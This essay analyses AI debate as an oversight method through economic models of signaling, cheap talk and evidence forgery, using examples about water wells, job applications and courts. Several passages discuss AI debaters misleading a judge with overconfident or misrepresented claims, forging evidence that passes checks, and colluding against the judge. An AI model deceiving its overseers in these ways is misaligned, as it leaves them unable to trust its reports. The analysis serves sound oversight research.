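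Before ChatGPT, writing a careful proposal helped workers win jobs. A proposal that scored one standard deviation above average improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. In the last four months of the data, a one-standard-deviation advantage was worth $14.85. The value of each point on the 18-point scale fell more steeply, from about $9 to a little over $3, because scores had become more spread out.

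Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal usually wrote a better one, and workers with better proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. But among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower on average. Proposals also stopped predicting which hired workers would do the job well.

Galdin and Silbert used data from before ChatGPT to estimate each worker's ability and costs, then simulated the same market without written proposals. Employers in the simulation saw only prices and visible characteristics such as reputation. They hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they struggled to compete on price alone.

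In the real market, proposals had lost only some of their value. The simulation also holds everything else constant, including any effect of AI on workers' productivity. The 19% and 14% therefore estimate what would happen if proposals gave employers no information, not what happened to workers after 2022.

### What employers did instead

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the launch of the writing tool on the same platform, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured how well a letter fitted a job by comparing the important words in the letter with those in the job description.

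Cui and colleagues compared workers who had access to the tool with workers who did not. Using it improved a letter's fit to the job by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written generic letters improved most, which narrowed the gap between them and better writers. Workers submitted over three-quarters of the letters within a minute of clicking the button.

Employers quickly began giving tailored letters less weight. The link between tailoring and a callback (a private conversation with the employer) weakened by 52% after the tool's launch. The drop began in the first month and lasted through the period studied. It was 51% among employers who had hired on the platform before and 28.5% among those who had not. However, OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the launch, so the tool may not account for all of the change.

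Workers who did not use the tool also lost out. The link between letters and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. Some of those other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, but employers could not reliably tell which letters a person had written, so writing a letter oneself helped an applicant less than before.

Employers relied more on evidence that a writing tool could not produce. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which is based on past jobs and reviews, grew 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work, and wages stayed about the same.

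This need not contradict the simulation, because the two studies measure different things. Cui and colleagues counted how many jobs employers filled, while Galdin and Silbert's largest effects concern which workers got them. A market can fill as many jobs as before with less able people. How much damage this does depends on how well a work history can replace a letter. Galdin and Silbert's estimates suggest it is a poor substitute, since visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability. Reputation also can't help capable newcomers who have no reviews.

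A cover letter, like a peacock's tail, was informative because it took effort to produce. Applicants couldn't challenge each other's letters the way debaters can challenge each other's evidence. The job market is therefore good evidence of what happens when readers rely on visible effort, but not of what happens when an opponent can reply.

### When AI makes applicants easier to tell apart

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the better letters brought no additional interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

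AI can also make signals more informative. From experiments on hiring and start-up investment, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* estimates that giving applicants and founders access to ChatGPT reduced the accuracy of employers' and investors' judgements by 4–9%. But accuracy improved when the applicants or founders came from countries where English is not the main language.

In the study's model, both results are possible, depending on whether AI improves the signals of experts or non-experts more. Suppose a skilled programmer and an unskilled applicant both write poor English, and their applications score 4 and 3 out of 10. If AI fixes the language in both, the programmer's knowledge may show and raise her score to 8, while the other applicant's score rises only to 5 because he has little to say. The gap grows from one point to three. If both applicants already write fluently and AI instead supplies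 the technical knowledge he lacks, the gap shrinks.

Likewise, AI assistance in a debate helps the judge if it benefits the defender of a true claim more than the defender of a false one, but harms her if it mainly gives the false claim detail and apparent expertise that it would otherwise lack.

### Supervised trials and the limits of checking

When application documents stop being informative, an employer can watch applicants work. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests, or paying someone to do the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. Vaccari models how such trials interact with letters that are easier to write.

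Suppose being recognised as able is worth 10 to an applicant. An AI tool, including its price, reduces the cost of each unit of quality in a letter from 5 to 2 for a weak applicant and from 3 to 1.5 for a strong one. To deter the weak applicant from matching it, the strong applicant's letter now needs five units of quality instead of two. The strong applicant's total cost rises from 6 to 7.5 because the tool cut the weak applicant's cost per unit by a larger proportion.

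A supervised trial gives the strong applicant a bigger advantage. Suppose it costs him 40% of what it costs a weak applicant. If the employer can offer a trial that costs the weak applicant 6, it costs the strong applicant 2.40. The letter then has to impose a further cost of only 4 on the weak applicant, which takes two units with the tool and costs the strong applicant 3, bringing his total to 5.40. A longer trial that costs the weak applicant 10 would deter him by itself, so the strong applicant's cost would be 4 and nobody would need help with a letter.

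Vaccari proves that more capacity for such trials can leave the employer knowing less, because the company that sells the AI tool responds too. When capacity is low, the company may earn most by helping strong applicants write the impressive letters that set them apart. Longer trials make those letters less necessary, so the company may earn more by redesigning its tool and prices for weak applicants. Weak and strong applicants then submit the same letter and do the same trial, and the employer can no longer tell them apart.

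That result assumes a single seller who chooses the tool and its price for profit. If several companies sell the same tool, Vaccari finds an equilibrium in which the price drops to the cost of computing and the signals fully reveal ability. Debate has no such seller, but training adapts debaters to the judge's checks because it rewards whatever wins. If she checks one kind of evidence more carefully, debaters may learn to rely on the kinds she doesn't check.

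## What a judge can learn from words that cost nothing

If AI makes convincing evidence ever easier to produce, debate approaches what economists call cheap talk, which they have studied since the early 1980s. In cheap talk, messages cost the sender nothing, commit the sender to nothing, and nobody can check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, divides most theories of direct communication into those where senders can withhold information but cannot lie and those where they can lie at no cost.

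Free messages can still be informative, depending on what the sender wants.

### An adviser who wants slightly too much

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Suppose a village council must decide how much to spend on treating its well water. A hydrologist knows how contaminated the water is, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the council considers every level equally likely. The council wants its spending to match the contamination, so at a level of 0.40 it wants to spend 0.40. The hydrologist always wants the council to spend 0.05 more than the contamination level. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between actual spending and the amount that side wants.

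If the council believed exact figures, the hydrologist would add 0.05 to each one. The council would start subtracting 0.05, she would add more, and the figures would soon be useless. But the council can believe her if she tells it only which of three ranges the contamination falls in. It then spends the midpoint of that range.

| Message | Contamination | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
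| Medium | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

Suppose the true level is 0.10, so the hydrologist wants the council to spend 0.15. The council will spend 0.083 less than she wants if she reports "low" and 0.15 more than she wants if she reports "medium". She would like to exaggerate slightly, but with only three messages available she can only exaggerate a lot, so she truthfully reports "low".

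At the boundary between two ranges, the hydrologist must be indifferent between the two messages. At 0.133, she wants spending of 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.300. This holds at every boundary only if each range is longer than the one below it by four times her bias, or 0.2. At most three ranges fit, with the lowest 0.133 long. With four, even if the lowest had no length, the others would need lengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than the whole scale. If her bias is 0.25 or more, even two ranges don't fit, and she can convey nothing.

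At a bias of 0.05, the three messages reduce the council's typical error (the root mean square) from 0.29 to 0.13. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form in a much broader class of cases, and that under certain conditions the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum, fixed mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was right. A "babbling" equilibrium also always exists, in which the hydrologist's messages are unrelated to the contamination and the council ignores them.

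The hydrologist can be informative because what she wants depends on the truth. She wants more spending on a badly contaminated well than on a nearly clean one. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) considers an official who wants as much spending as possible whatever the truth is. If the official and the decision-maker meet only once, the official's messages carry no information in the only equilibrium, because if two messages led to different levels of spending, the official would always send the one that led to more.

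Free messages can be informative even when the sender and receiver have strongly conflicting interests. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) used a computer to search thousands of randomly generated games with three states of the world and three actions. In a few games, free signals remained informative even though the sender and receiver ranked the actions in opposite orders in every state. In a simplified example based on these games, the receiver's actions carried 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58. But the sender in that example preferred different actions in different states. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez do not claim that free signals can be informative in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

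### Why two experts can reveal everything

A council that doubts its hydrologist could also consult an expert with the opposite bias. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. It finds that consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. If the experts can also rebut each other in an extended debate, the decision-maker may learn the whole truth.

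How strongly this supports AI debate depends on what the experts want. A simpler case, in which both experts report at the same time, shows why. Suppose the council also asks an accountant, who always wants to spend 0.05 less than the council does. The council announces that if the hydrologist's figure is higher than the accountant's, it will spend either nothing or the maximum, depending on the figures. If the true level is 0.40 and the accountant reports it, the hydrologist would like to report 0.45. But the council would then spend nothing, which is much worse for her than 0.40. The accountant has the same reason not to report 0.35.

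Battaglini's 1999 draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* shows that such equilibria exist when the experts' combined bias is small compared with the range of possible truths. Battaglini considers them implausible because they depend on arbitrary beliefs about which expert is wrong when the two disagree. They also break down if the experts make honest mistakes, however rarely.

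The threat works because an extreme decision hurts both experts, who each want spending to be roughly right. It wouldn't work on two debaters who care only about winning, because any verdict that punishes one rewards the other.

Battaglini (2002) proves that two experts can generally reveal everything if the decision has more than one dimension, however large their conflict of interest. Suppose the council must decide how much to spend on filters and how much on a new pipe. A doctor wants too much spent on filters and a builder wants too much spent on the pipe, but neither is biased about the other item. The council asks the doctor about the pipe and the builder about the filters, and neither has a reason to lie.

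The same approach works for experts who are biased about both amounts. If the doctor wants one unit too much of each, she has no bias about the difference between them, so the council can trust her on that. It then needs a second expert whose bias lies along a different line. Battaglini's draft shows that this equilibrium survives occasional mistakes, unlike the one based on threats. But it fails if the two biases lie along the same line, even in opposite directions, as they do when two debaters argue over a single verdict.

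### A derivation from the minimax theorem

A short derivation from the minimax theorem shows what happens when the debaters care only about winning. Suppose two equally able debaters know everything about the well. The defender wants the verdict "safe" and the critic wants "contaminated". Each can say or show anything without effort or penalty. The judge checks nothing, and beforehand knows only how common safe wells are. She reads the debate and decides by some rule, which may involve chance.

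To keep the example small, suppose each debater can show either a laboratory report or a set of photographs. The judge's rule might give these chances of a "safe" verdict:

| | Critic shows a report | Critic shows photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Defender shows a report | 80% | 50% |
| Defender shows photographs | 40% | 70% |

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that every finite zero-sum game between two players has a value. One player can guarantee at least that result on average, and the other can prevent him from getting more. Here the value is a 60% chance that the defender wins. The defender can guarantee that chance by tossing a coin to decide what to show. The critic can keep it from going higher by showing a report one time in three and photographs otherwise.

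The table is the same whether the well is clean or contaminated, so the debaters play the same game in both cases. When both play well, the judge declares 60% of clean wells and 60% of contaminated wells safe.

The same holds for any rule. Let *J* be the chance that the judge answers "safe" after a given debate. The defender chooses his strategy to maximise the average of *J*, and the critic chooses hers to minimise it. The value of the game is:

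*v* = max min *E*[*J*] = min max *E*[*J*]

The maximum is over the defender's strategies and the minimum is over the critic's. The formula does not include whether the claim is true, so *v* is the same for true and false claims. A longer debate or a stricter rule may change *v*, but by the same amount in both cases.

If *p* is the share of wells that are safe, the judge is right with probability *pv* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*). This is at most the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which she could achieve by ignoring the debate and always giving the more common answer. If half the wells are safe, she is right half the time under any rule. If 70% are safe, the rule in the table makes her right 54% of the time, compared with 70% if she always answered "safe".

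A defender might argue more hesitantly when the well is contaminated. But if the judge treated hesitation as a sign of contamination, the defender could gain by sounding confident, which takes no effort.

Adding an opponent therefore does not by itself produce information. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) treats a debate protocol as a zero-sum game and counts it as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. No protocol can meet that standard on hard questions unless the game differs between true and false claims.

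Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, reach a related conclusion about a judge who has already seen both AIs' initial answers. They prove that the incentive to win does not guarantee that the judge will do better than by ignoring the debate, because there is always an equilibrium in which the debaters' messages are uninformative. This is a worst-case result, and they note that it is compatible with experiments in which debate helped.

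Chen, Niu and colleagues had language models look for mistakes in other models' answers. For four of the six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model working alone, on a measure that gives extra weight to catching errors. The researchers found that debaters misled the judge by misrepresenting the task's requirements and making overconfident claims. Uninformative messages cannot explain such a large drop, because a judge could ignore them.

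### What has to vary with the truth

The derivation no longer applies once the game over a clean well differs from the game over a contaminated one. There are four ways it can differ:

1. The debaters have different messages available.
2. The messages cost them different amounts.
3. The judge can find out something about the well for herself.
4. The debaters want different verdicts.

In the examples below, winning is worth 10 to a debater and half the wells are safe, so a judge who had none of these differences to rely on would be right 50% of the time.

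#### Which messages are available

Suppose a laboratory issues a certificate only if the water passes its test, and nobody can forge the certificate. A judge who answers "safe" only when she sees a certificate is always right. The certificate is hard evidence, which a debater can present only if what it shows is true.

Now suppose forgery is free, but the judge recognises 40% of forged certificates. She wrongly accepts 60% of contaminated wells and is right 70% of the time overall. If she can't recognise any forgeries, her accuracy falls back to 50%. Cheap fabrication therefore weakens this source of information, but how much depends on what forgers can imitate. For example, no forger can produce a valid proof of a false theorem, even if trying is free.

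The true side may also have more or better evidence, even if both sides have some. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett, 2025) models debates in which the truth determines which arguments each side can use. In one scenario, a politician listens to two economists who support their views with historical examples. The politician checks that each example supports the economist who submitted it, and designs the contest to reveal which economist had more examples to choose from.

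A slight advantage in evidence can be enough for the true answer to win if the debate is long. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a debate in which AI systems that know the answer present evidence to a person who takes every item at face value. If there are two possible answers, the person may start out thinking the false one is nine times as likely. Each debater presents one item per round, and the evidence for the true answer is slightly stronger, so each round improves that answer's odds by about 10.5%. After 22 rounds, the person considers the true answer more likely. Two AIs that foresee this will both give the true answer from the start.

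However, if the evidence for the false answer is slightly stronger, both AIs give the false answer. More rounds only make the stronger side more certain to win. If evidence becomes easier to fabricate, a small advantage for the true answer could become a small advantage for the false one.

#### What the messages cost

Suppose anyone can forge a perfect certificate, but forging one costs 12, while a genuine one is free. Winning is worth only 10, so nobody forges, and the judge is right every time. If the cost of forgery drops to 1, every defender of a contaminated well forges a certificate, and she is right only half the time. Cheap fabrication removes this source of information outright. (A penalty for lying works differently, because it deters liars only if someone can find out that they lied.)

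Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, study two news sources with opposite biases. Each source loses more the further its report is from the truth. They find that adding the second source helps the audience if that source loses enough by lying. The second source limits how far the first can mislead people, but it also introduces distortions, which disappear as the second source's loss from lying grows. In this model, an opponent who loses almost nothing by lying may therefore not help much.

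*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models messages between two hostile groups. Under its standard assumptions, the receiver learns nothing from free messages, but messages become partly informative if their cost differs even slightly between types of sender. When the prize for winning a debate is large, a judge could use such a small difference only by demanding more documents than she has time to read.

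#### What the judge can find out

Suppose the defender submits a report with 100 readings, and that making up readings takes no effort. If the well is contaminated, at least one reading must be false. The judge has time to check one reading, for instance by repeating the measurement.

Without a critic, the judge has to pick a reading to check at random. If only one is false, she has a 1% chance of finding it, so she is right 50.5% of the time. A critic who knows which reading is false can point her to it. If the well is clean, the critic can only point to a true reading, which the check will confirm, so with the critic's help she is right every time.

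The critic can make claims as easily as the defender, and the judge doesn't have to believe either of them. She learns from her one check, which is far more useful because the critic tells her where to look. The same check would be enough for a report with 10,000 readings. She can still learn this way when evidence is easy to fabricate, as long as she can make a genuine measurement.

The example assumes that the critic can find the false reading. If she finds it only half the time and otherwise picks a reading at random, the judge is right about 75% of the time. The example also assumes that a false claim must lead to at least one false statement that the judge can check.

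#### What the debaters want

Suppose the defender gains 10 from winning, but he lives in the village and would lose 15 if the judge declared a contaminated well safe. If the well is contaminated, winning would leave him 5 worse off than losing, so he would admit the contamination. If it is clean, he still wants to win, so he would say it is safe. The judge can therefore rely on his word, even though giving it costs him nothing.

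If he would lose only 5, he would still be 5 ahead if he won, so he would argue for "safe" either way. The judge would be right only half the time, as before. In a two-sided debate over a single verdict, a debater's concern for the truth makes no difference unless it outweighs the reward for winning.

With more debaters, a much weaker concern about whether the person is right can decide the outcome. In Sornwanee's model, each AI chooses an answer after seeing the earlier ones, and the AIs that chose the winning answer have an equal chance of the reward. With three AIs, the majority's answer wins because it has more evidence behind it. If the first two disagree, the third can make either answer win and has the same chance of the reward both ways, so even a very slight preference for the person to be right or wrong settles its choice. The first two anticipate this, so if all three slightly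 prefer the person to be wrong, they all give the false answer. Two or four AIs with that preference all give the true answer if it is slightly easier to support.

Chen, Niu and colleagues propose changing the debaters' goals by rewarding them for how much information they add about the correct answer. Calculating that reward requires the correct answer, which a supervisor doesn't have for the questions debate is meant to settle. In their implementation, they instead tell the models to add missing evidence and acknowledge each other's correct points. Making evidence easier to fabricate doesn't directly change the debaters' goals, but training that rewards only winning gives them no reason to aim for the truth.

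## Evidence that can be checked and evidence that can be forged

A debater cannot falsify hard evidence but can withhold it. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why withholding it often doesn't help.

Suppose several landowners are each selling a plot with a well. A laboratory has graded each well's water from 0 to 100, with every grade equally likely, and a buyer will pay $100 for each point she expects. An owner can show her his certificate or withhold it, but he cannot alter it. If she assumed that owners who withheld their certificates had average water, she would offer each of them $5,000, and every owner with a grade above 50 would show his certificate. The remaining owners would then average 25, so those above 25 would show theirs too. This continues until only an owner with the worst possible grade has nothing to gain by showing his certificate.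 The buyer therefore learns every grade, although nobody has to reveal anything. Economists call this process unravelling.

The argument assumes that the buyer knows the owner has a certificate. If some owners never had their water tested, an owner with a bad grade can pretend to be one of them. The argument also assumes that showing the certificate is free. If it costs $1,000, owners with grades below 20 stay silent. Silent owners then have an average grade of 10, so an owner with a grade of 20 ends up with $1,000 whether or not he shows his certificate. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* finds a similar effect among competing parties, who typically never reveal everything when reporting is costly.

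### When an opponent has the evidence too

A buyer dealing with one owner has to work out what his silence means. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition can reduce how much she has to infer. Suppose a rival who wants the sale to fail also has a copy of the certificate. The rival shows the grade if it is bad and the owner shows it if it is good, because whichever side the truth helps has both the evidence and a reason to produce it. In Sanesi and Vaccari's model, two sources with opposite biases always lead the receiver to the right decision if she can fully verify their reports.

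Often no single piece of evidence proves a whole claim. One document cannot show that a well has always been clean, although one bad reading can show that it hasn't. Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi found in 1995 that such partial proof can be enough when the speakers' interests conflict, because the judge can believe a claim unless someone refutes it. This works only if someone can refute every false claim with evidence.

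### Debates made up of true facts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) applies similar reasoning to AI debate. In its "feature debate", the world is a long list of facts, such as the pixels of an image, and both debaters know all of them. The answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of these facts. The debaters choose their answers at the same time, then take turns revealing one fact each. The judge updates her estimate after each fact, and the debater whose answer is closer to her final estimate wins.

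Kovařík and Carey leave lying out of their debate model because it would be a bad move if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test the statement and penalise the liar. Their judge can verify one fact per debate.

They prove that the debate produces the right answer if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, since either debater can then reveal all the facts alone. With even one turn too few, the error can reach its maximum, and they describe three kinds of question on which this happens.

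An honest debater can lose when the true side has more to prove than the turns allow. Suppose a well is safe only if it passed all ten of its tests, and the judge thinks it was equally likely to pass or fail each one. The well passed all ten, but each debater has only five turns. The honest debater reveals five passes, while his opponent reveals irrelevant facts about the pump. The judge then thinks there is a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, that the well also passed the other five tests.

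Kovařík and Carey's judge makes this mistake because she treats the facts as if they had come up by chance and ignores why the debaters chose them. A judge who applied the unravelling argument would notice that the opponent knows every result and could have won by revealing one failed test. Since he never did, she can conclude that no test failed.

In another kind of question, each new fact can reverse the answer. An example is whether a lamp is on when it has many switches and flipping any one of them turns it on or off. As the judge learns the position of each switch, she may stay undecided until the last one, or confidently change her mind after each.

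In the third kind, the dishonest debater can stall. He might point out that the sampling bottle had once held paint, so the honest debater has to use a turn to show that the laboratory sterilised it. Some objections take several turns to answer, and the judge may run out of patience first. Theorists have designed recursive debate protocols partly to limit this burden.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that if changing who speaks last makes a large difference to the debaters' scores, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. This warning sign misses some failures, such as the example of the ten tests, where the judge ends up at 3% whoever speaks last.

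True facts can also mislead a judge who hears only some of them. Suppose five facts support the true answer, each doubling its odds, and two facts count against it, each dividing its odds by four. Starting from even odds, all seven facts make the true answer twice as likely as the false one, a probability of 67%. But if each debater has time to present only two facts, the true side multiplies the odds by 4 and the false side divides them by 16, so the judge ends up at 20% because she never hears the true side's other three facts. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that even when the verdict is correct and the statements are accurate, debaters can still choose what to present and how to frame it.

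### Forgery at a price

If the opponent misses a lie, or the judge cannot test it, lying may be a good strategy after all. Economists have studied the cases between hard evidence and cheap talk by assuming that something deters people from lying. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik lists three deterrents: penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying, and people's dislike of lying. Generative AI mainly reduces the effort needed to falsify evidence.

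In Kartik's model, a sender reports his own quality on a scale with a maximum, and faces a larger penalty the more he exaggerates. Almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver allows for it. A sender who told the truth would do worse, because the receiver would discount his report too and underestimate him. Senders near the top of the scale run out of room to exaggerate, so they cluster at the highest claims. Reports are close to the truth when the penalty is very large, but as it approaches zero, many more senders make the same extreme claims.

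#### Two witnesses who both exaggerate

Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, apply the idea to a court in which an arbiter sets damages. The plaintiff gains 1 for every unit added to the award, and overstating the damages by *d* units costs him *d*²/2. His marginal cost of overstating is therefore *d*, which equals his marginal gain when *d* = 1, so he overstates by 1. The arbiter expects this, subtracts 1 and awards the right amount.

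If the defendant testifies too, the arbiter averages the two figures. Each party then has half the influence the plaintiff had when testifying alone, so the plaintiff overstates by only 0.5 and the defendant understates by the same amount. The total cost of falsification falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If they testify in turn, there is also an equilibrium in which neither falsifies, because the second party would respond to any exaggeration by exaggerating too.

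If falsification costs a tenth as much in the same calculation, a lone plaintiff overstates by 10 and spends 5 on it, ten times as much as before. The arbiter can still find the truth by subtracting 10, but only if he knows about the change. If he keeps subtracting 1, he awards 9 too much. With two equally skilled parties, one overstates by 5 and the other understates by 5, so the average of their claims is right whether or not the arbiter knows about the change.

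An opponent is therefore particularly useful when how hard it is to forge evidence is changing quickly. However, this result depends on an unbounded scale and a decision that can fall between the two reports, whereas a debate judge usually has to pick a winner.

#### A decision with only two options

In *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021), two senders with opposite biases know how strong the case for one option is, and each reports a figure for that strength to the judge. The penalty for lying grows with the size of the lie. In some equilibria the judge always decides correctly, but Vaccari considers them implausible, partly because they break down if even a little noise affects the reports.

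In the equilibria he considers plausible, both senders tell the truth about clear-cut cases, because a sender would lose more by telling a lie large enough to change the decision than it would gain by winning. In closer cases, each sometimes lies, and the judge sometimes decides wrongly. If the senders are evenly matched, the judge does best by following the more extreme report.

An example from Sanesi and Vaccari helps show how the price of lying matters. The strength of the case is a number, and the judge should say yes if it is above zero and no if it is below. The senders disagree about the decision whenever the number is between −1 and 1. Their formulas give the following results as lying becomes cheaper:

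| Price of a given lie | Cases in which the senders sometimes lie |
|---|---|
| Original price | −0.39 to 0.39 |
| One tenth | −0.77 to 0.77 |
| One hundredth | −0.96 to 0.96 |

When the price of lying falls to a hundredth of its original level, the senders sometimes lie in nearly every case on which they disagree. Debaters who always want to win disagree about every case, so there is no outer limit on the range of cases in which they sometimes lie. If the reward for winning is fixed, the same cut in price makes that range ten times as wide.

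In 1998 Hyun Song Shin compared trials in which opposing parties present evidence with trials in which the judge investigates for herself. He found that opposing parties were always better for the judge if nobody could falsify evidence, and suspected that this condition was essential. Vaccari confirms this by proving that if falsifying evidence is possible, however difficult, the judge's own investigation can be better when it is accurate enough and likely enough to succeed.

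Sanesi and Vaccari add that a receiver who is sceptical enough may learn more from one biased source than from two opposed ones. They also show that truth-telling can be an equilibrium with three or more sources if one outlier cannot overturn what the others agree on.

### How much an exhibit is worth when anyone can forge one

These models let lies vary in size. A forged document is often simpler, because it either passes as genuine or doesn't.

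Suppose a judge hears 100 true claims and 100 false ones. Every true claim comes with a genuine exhibit, such as a laboratory report. When forgery is difficult, only two of the false claims come with a forged exhibit that looks just as good. The judge sees 102 exhibits, of which 100 support true claims, so a claim with an exhibit has a 98% chance of being true.

Once forging an exhibit takes no effort, every false claim has one too, and the chance that a claim with an exhibit is true falls to 50%. Suppose the judge checks every exhibit, 100 genuine and 100 forged, catching 90% of the forgeries and never rejecting a genuine one. Of the 110 exhibits that pass, 100 are genuine, so the chance rises to 91%.

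| | False claims with an exhibit that passes | Chance that a claim with such an exhibit is true |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery is difficult | 2% | 98% |
| Forgery is free, no checks | 100% | 50% |
| Forgery is free, checks catch 90% | 10% | 91% |

If *f* is the share of false claims with an exhibit that passes the judge's checks, the chance that a claim with a passing exhibit is true is 1/(1 + *f*). Easier fabrication can raise *f* only as far as the checks allow. To bring the chance back to 98%, the judge needs checks that catch 98% of forgeries, or she can ask for two exhibits. If each forgery has an independent 10% chance of passing, only 1% of false claims get both through, and the chance rises to 99%. But if the same weakness in her checks lets both through, the second exhibit adds nothing.

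A judge who doesn't know that forgery has become easier is in the worst position, because she still believes that 98% of claims with exhibits are true when only half are.

### When losing is enough to deter a forger

Kovařík and Carey's argument for leaving out lies also depends on a penalty. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim and will lose unless he forges an exhibit. Winning is worth *V* more to him than losing. Forgery is free, but the judge catches it with probability *q*, and he then pays a penalty *F* on top of losing. On average, forging gains him:

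(1 − *q*)*V* − *qF*

He is better off not forging, or at least no worse off, if *q* is at least *V*/(*V* + *F*).

| Penalty beyond losing | Detection rate needed to deter him |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Equal to the value of winning | 50% |
| 9 times the value of winning | 10% |
| 99 times the value of winning | 1% |

Suppose a debater will lose unless he forges evidence, and the only penalty for getting caught is losing. If forging is free, it is worth trying even if it fails 99 times in 100, so only certain detection will deter him. The cost of fabrication used to lower the detection rate needed. If forging the evidence costs half of what winning is worth, a 50% detection rate is enough to deter him without any extra penalty. When AI removes that cost, the required rate rises to 100%.

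The judge can still reach good verdicts when nothing deters debaters from forging evidence, so how often debaters lie is a poor measure of how well the debate works. If forging carries no penalty, every debater with a false claim forges. If the judge detects 90% of forgeries, then out of 50 true and 50 false claims, she accepts all 50 true ones and rejects 45 of the false ones, which makes her right 95% of the time.

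But relying on detection alone means the judge has to check the evidence in every debate, and the detection rate may fall below 90% because training rewards the forgeries that pass. If the penalty were large enough, forging would lose points on average, and training would discourage it.

#### Debaters who choose their own answers

The debater in this calculation has a strong reason to lie because he was assigned the false side. In Kovařík and Carey's model and in the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, debaters choose their own answers.

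Suppose two equally able debaters can each choose between the true answer and a false one, and the judge detects a forgery with probability *q*. If both choose the true answer, each wins half the time. If one switches to the false answer and supports it with a forgery, he wins only when the judge misses it, with probability 1 − *q*, so switching lowers his chance of winning if *q* is above 50%. The true answer is also his better choice if his opponent has chosen the false one, because it then wins with probability *q*. A detection rate just above 50% is therefore enough for both to choose the truth, without any extra penalty. A debater assigned the false side would forge at any detection rate below 100%.

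This calculation assumes that a true answer always beats a false one when the judge catches the forgery. If she catches fewer than half of the forgeries, the incentive reverses and both debaters choose the false answer. A debater with the true answer may also add forged exhibits to a weak case if he expects the judge to miss them.

### Audits and penalties

Checking every exhibit may be impractical, so a judge might audit a random sample, as tax authorities do. If she audits one exhibit in 20 and catches 90% of the forgeries she audits, she catches 4.5% of all forgeries. To deter forgery, the penalty then has to be at least 21 times the value of winning.

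Emons and Fluet note that an arbiter could get the truth by punishing both parties heavily whenever their reports differ, but that perjury cases are very rare and slanted testimony is common. An AI developer can set a large penalty more easily than a court can, because the penalty is only a number in the training reward.

However, large penalties can also deter honest debaters, because judges sometimes mistake genuine evidence for forgery. Suppose an honest debater needs an exhibit to win, and the judge mistakes genuine exhibits for forgeries with probability *e*. Presenting the exhibit is worthwhile only if *e* is less than *V*/(*V* + *F*), the same threshold that *q* must exceed to deter forgers. A penalty can therefore deter forgery without silencing honest debaters only if the threshold lies between *e* and *q*.

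For example, suppose random audits catch 4.5% of forgeries and wrongly condemn 1% of genuine exhibits. With a penalty of 30 times the value of winning, forging loses on average once audits catch more than 3.2% of forgeries. An honest debater then gains an average of 0.69 times the value of winning, and a forger loses 0.40 times. If the audits wrongly condemned 4% of genuine exhibits, the honest debater would also lose on average and would do better to present nothing. If they condemned genuine and forged exhibits equally often, no penalty could deter forgers without deterring honest debaters just as much.

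Who receives the penalty also matters. If nobody does, the game is no longer zero-sum, and Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters in such games may have a reason to cooperate against the judge. Two forgers could avoid penalties by not reporting each other's forgeries. Awarding the penalty to the opponent keeps the game zero-sum but gives that opponent another reason to make accusations.

### Reputation

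A bad reputation can act as a penalty. Suppose that after the judge catches a debater forging evidence, nobody believes him for 20 debates, each of which would have been worth half a win to him. He loses the equivalent of ten wins, so a detection rate of about 9% is enough to deter him.

Kartik gives the example of stock analysts whose firms do business with the companies they rate. These analysts tend to inflate their recommendations, but they also benefit later from a reputation for accuracy.

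AI debaters may not respond to reputation as people do. If training rewards a model only for the current debate, being trusted less in later debates doesn't affect what it learns. And if both debaters are copies of one model, a record of forgery counts equally against both, so it doesn't help the judge choose between them.

### False accusations of forgery

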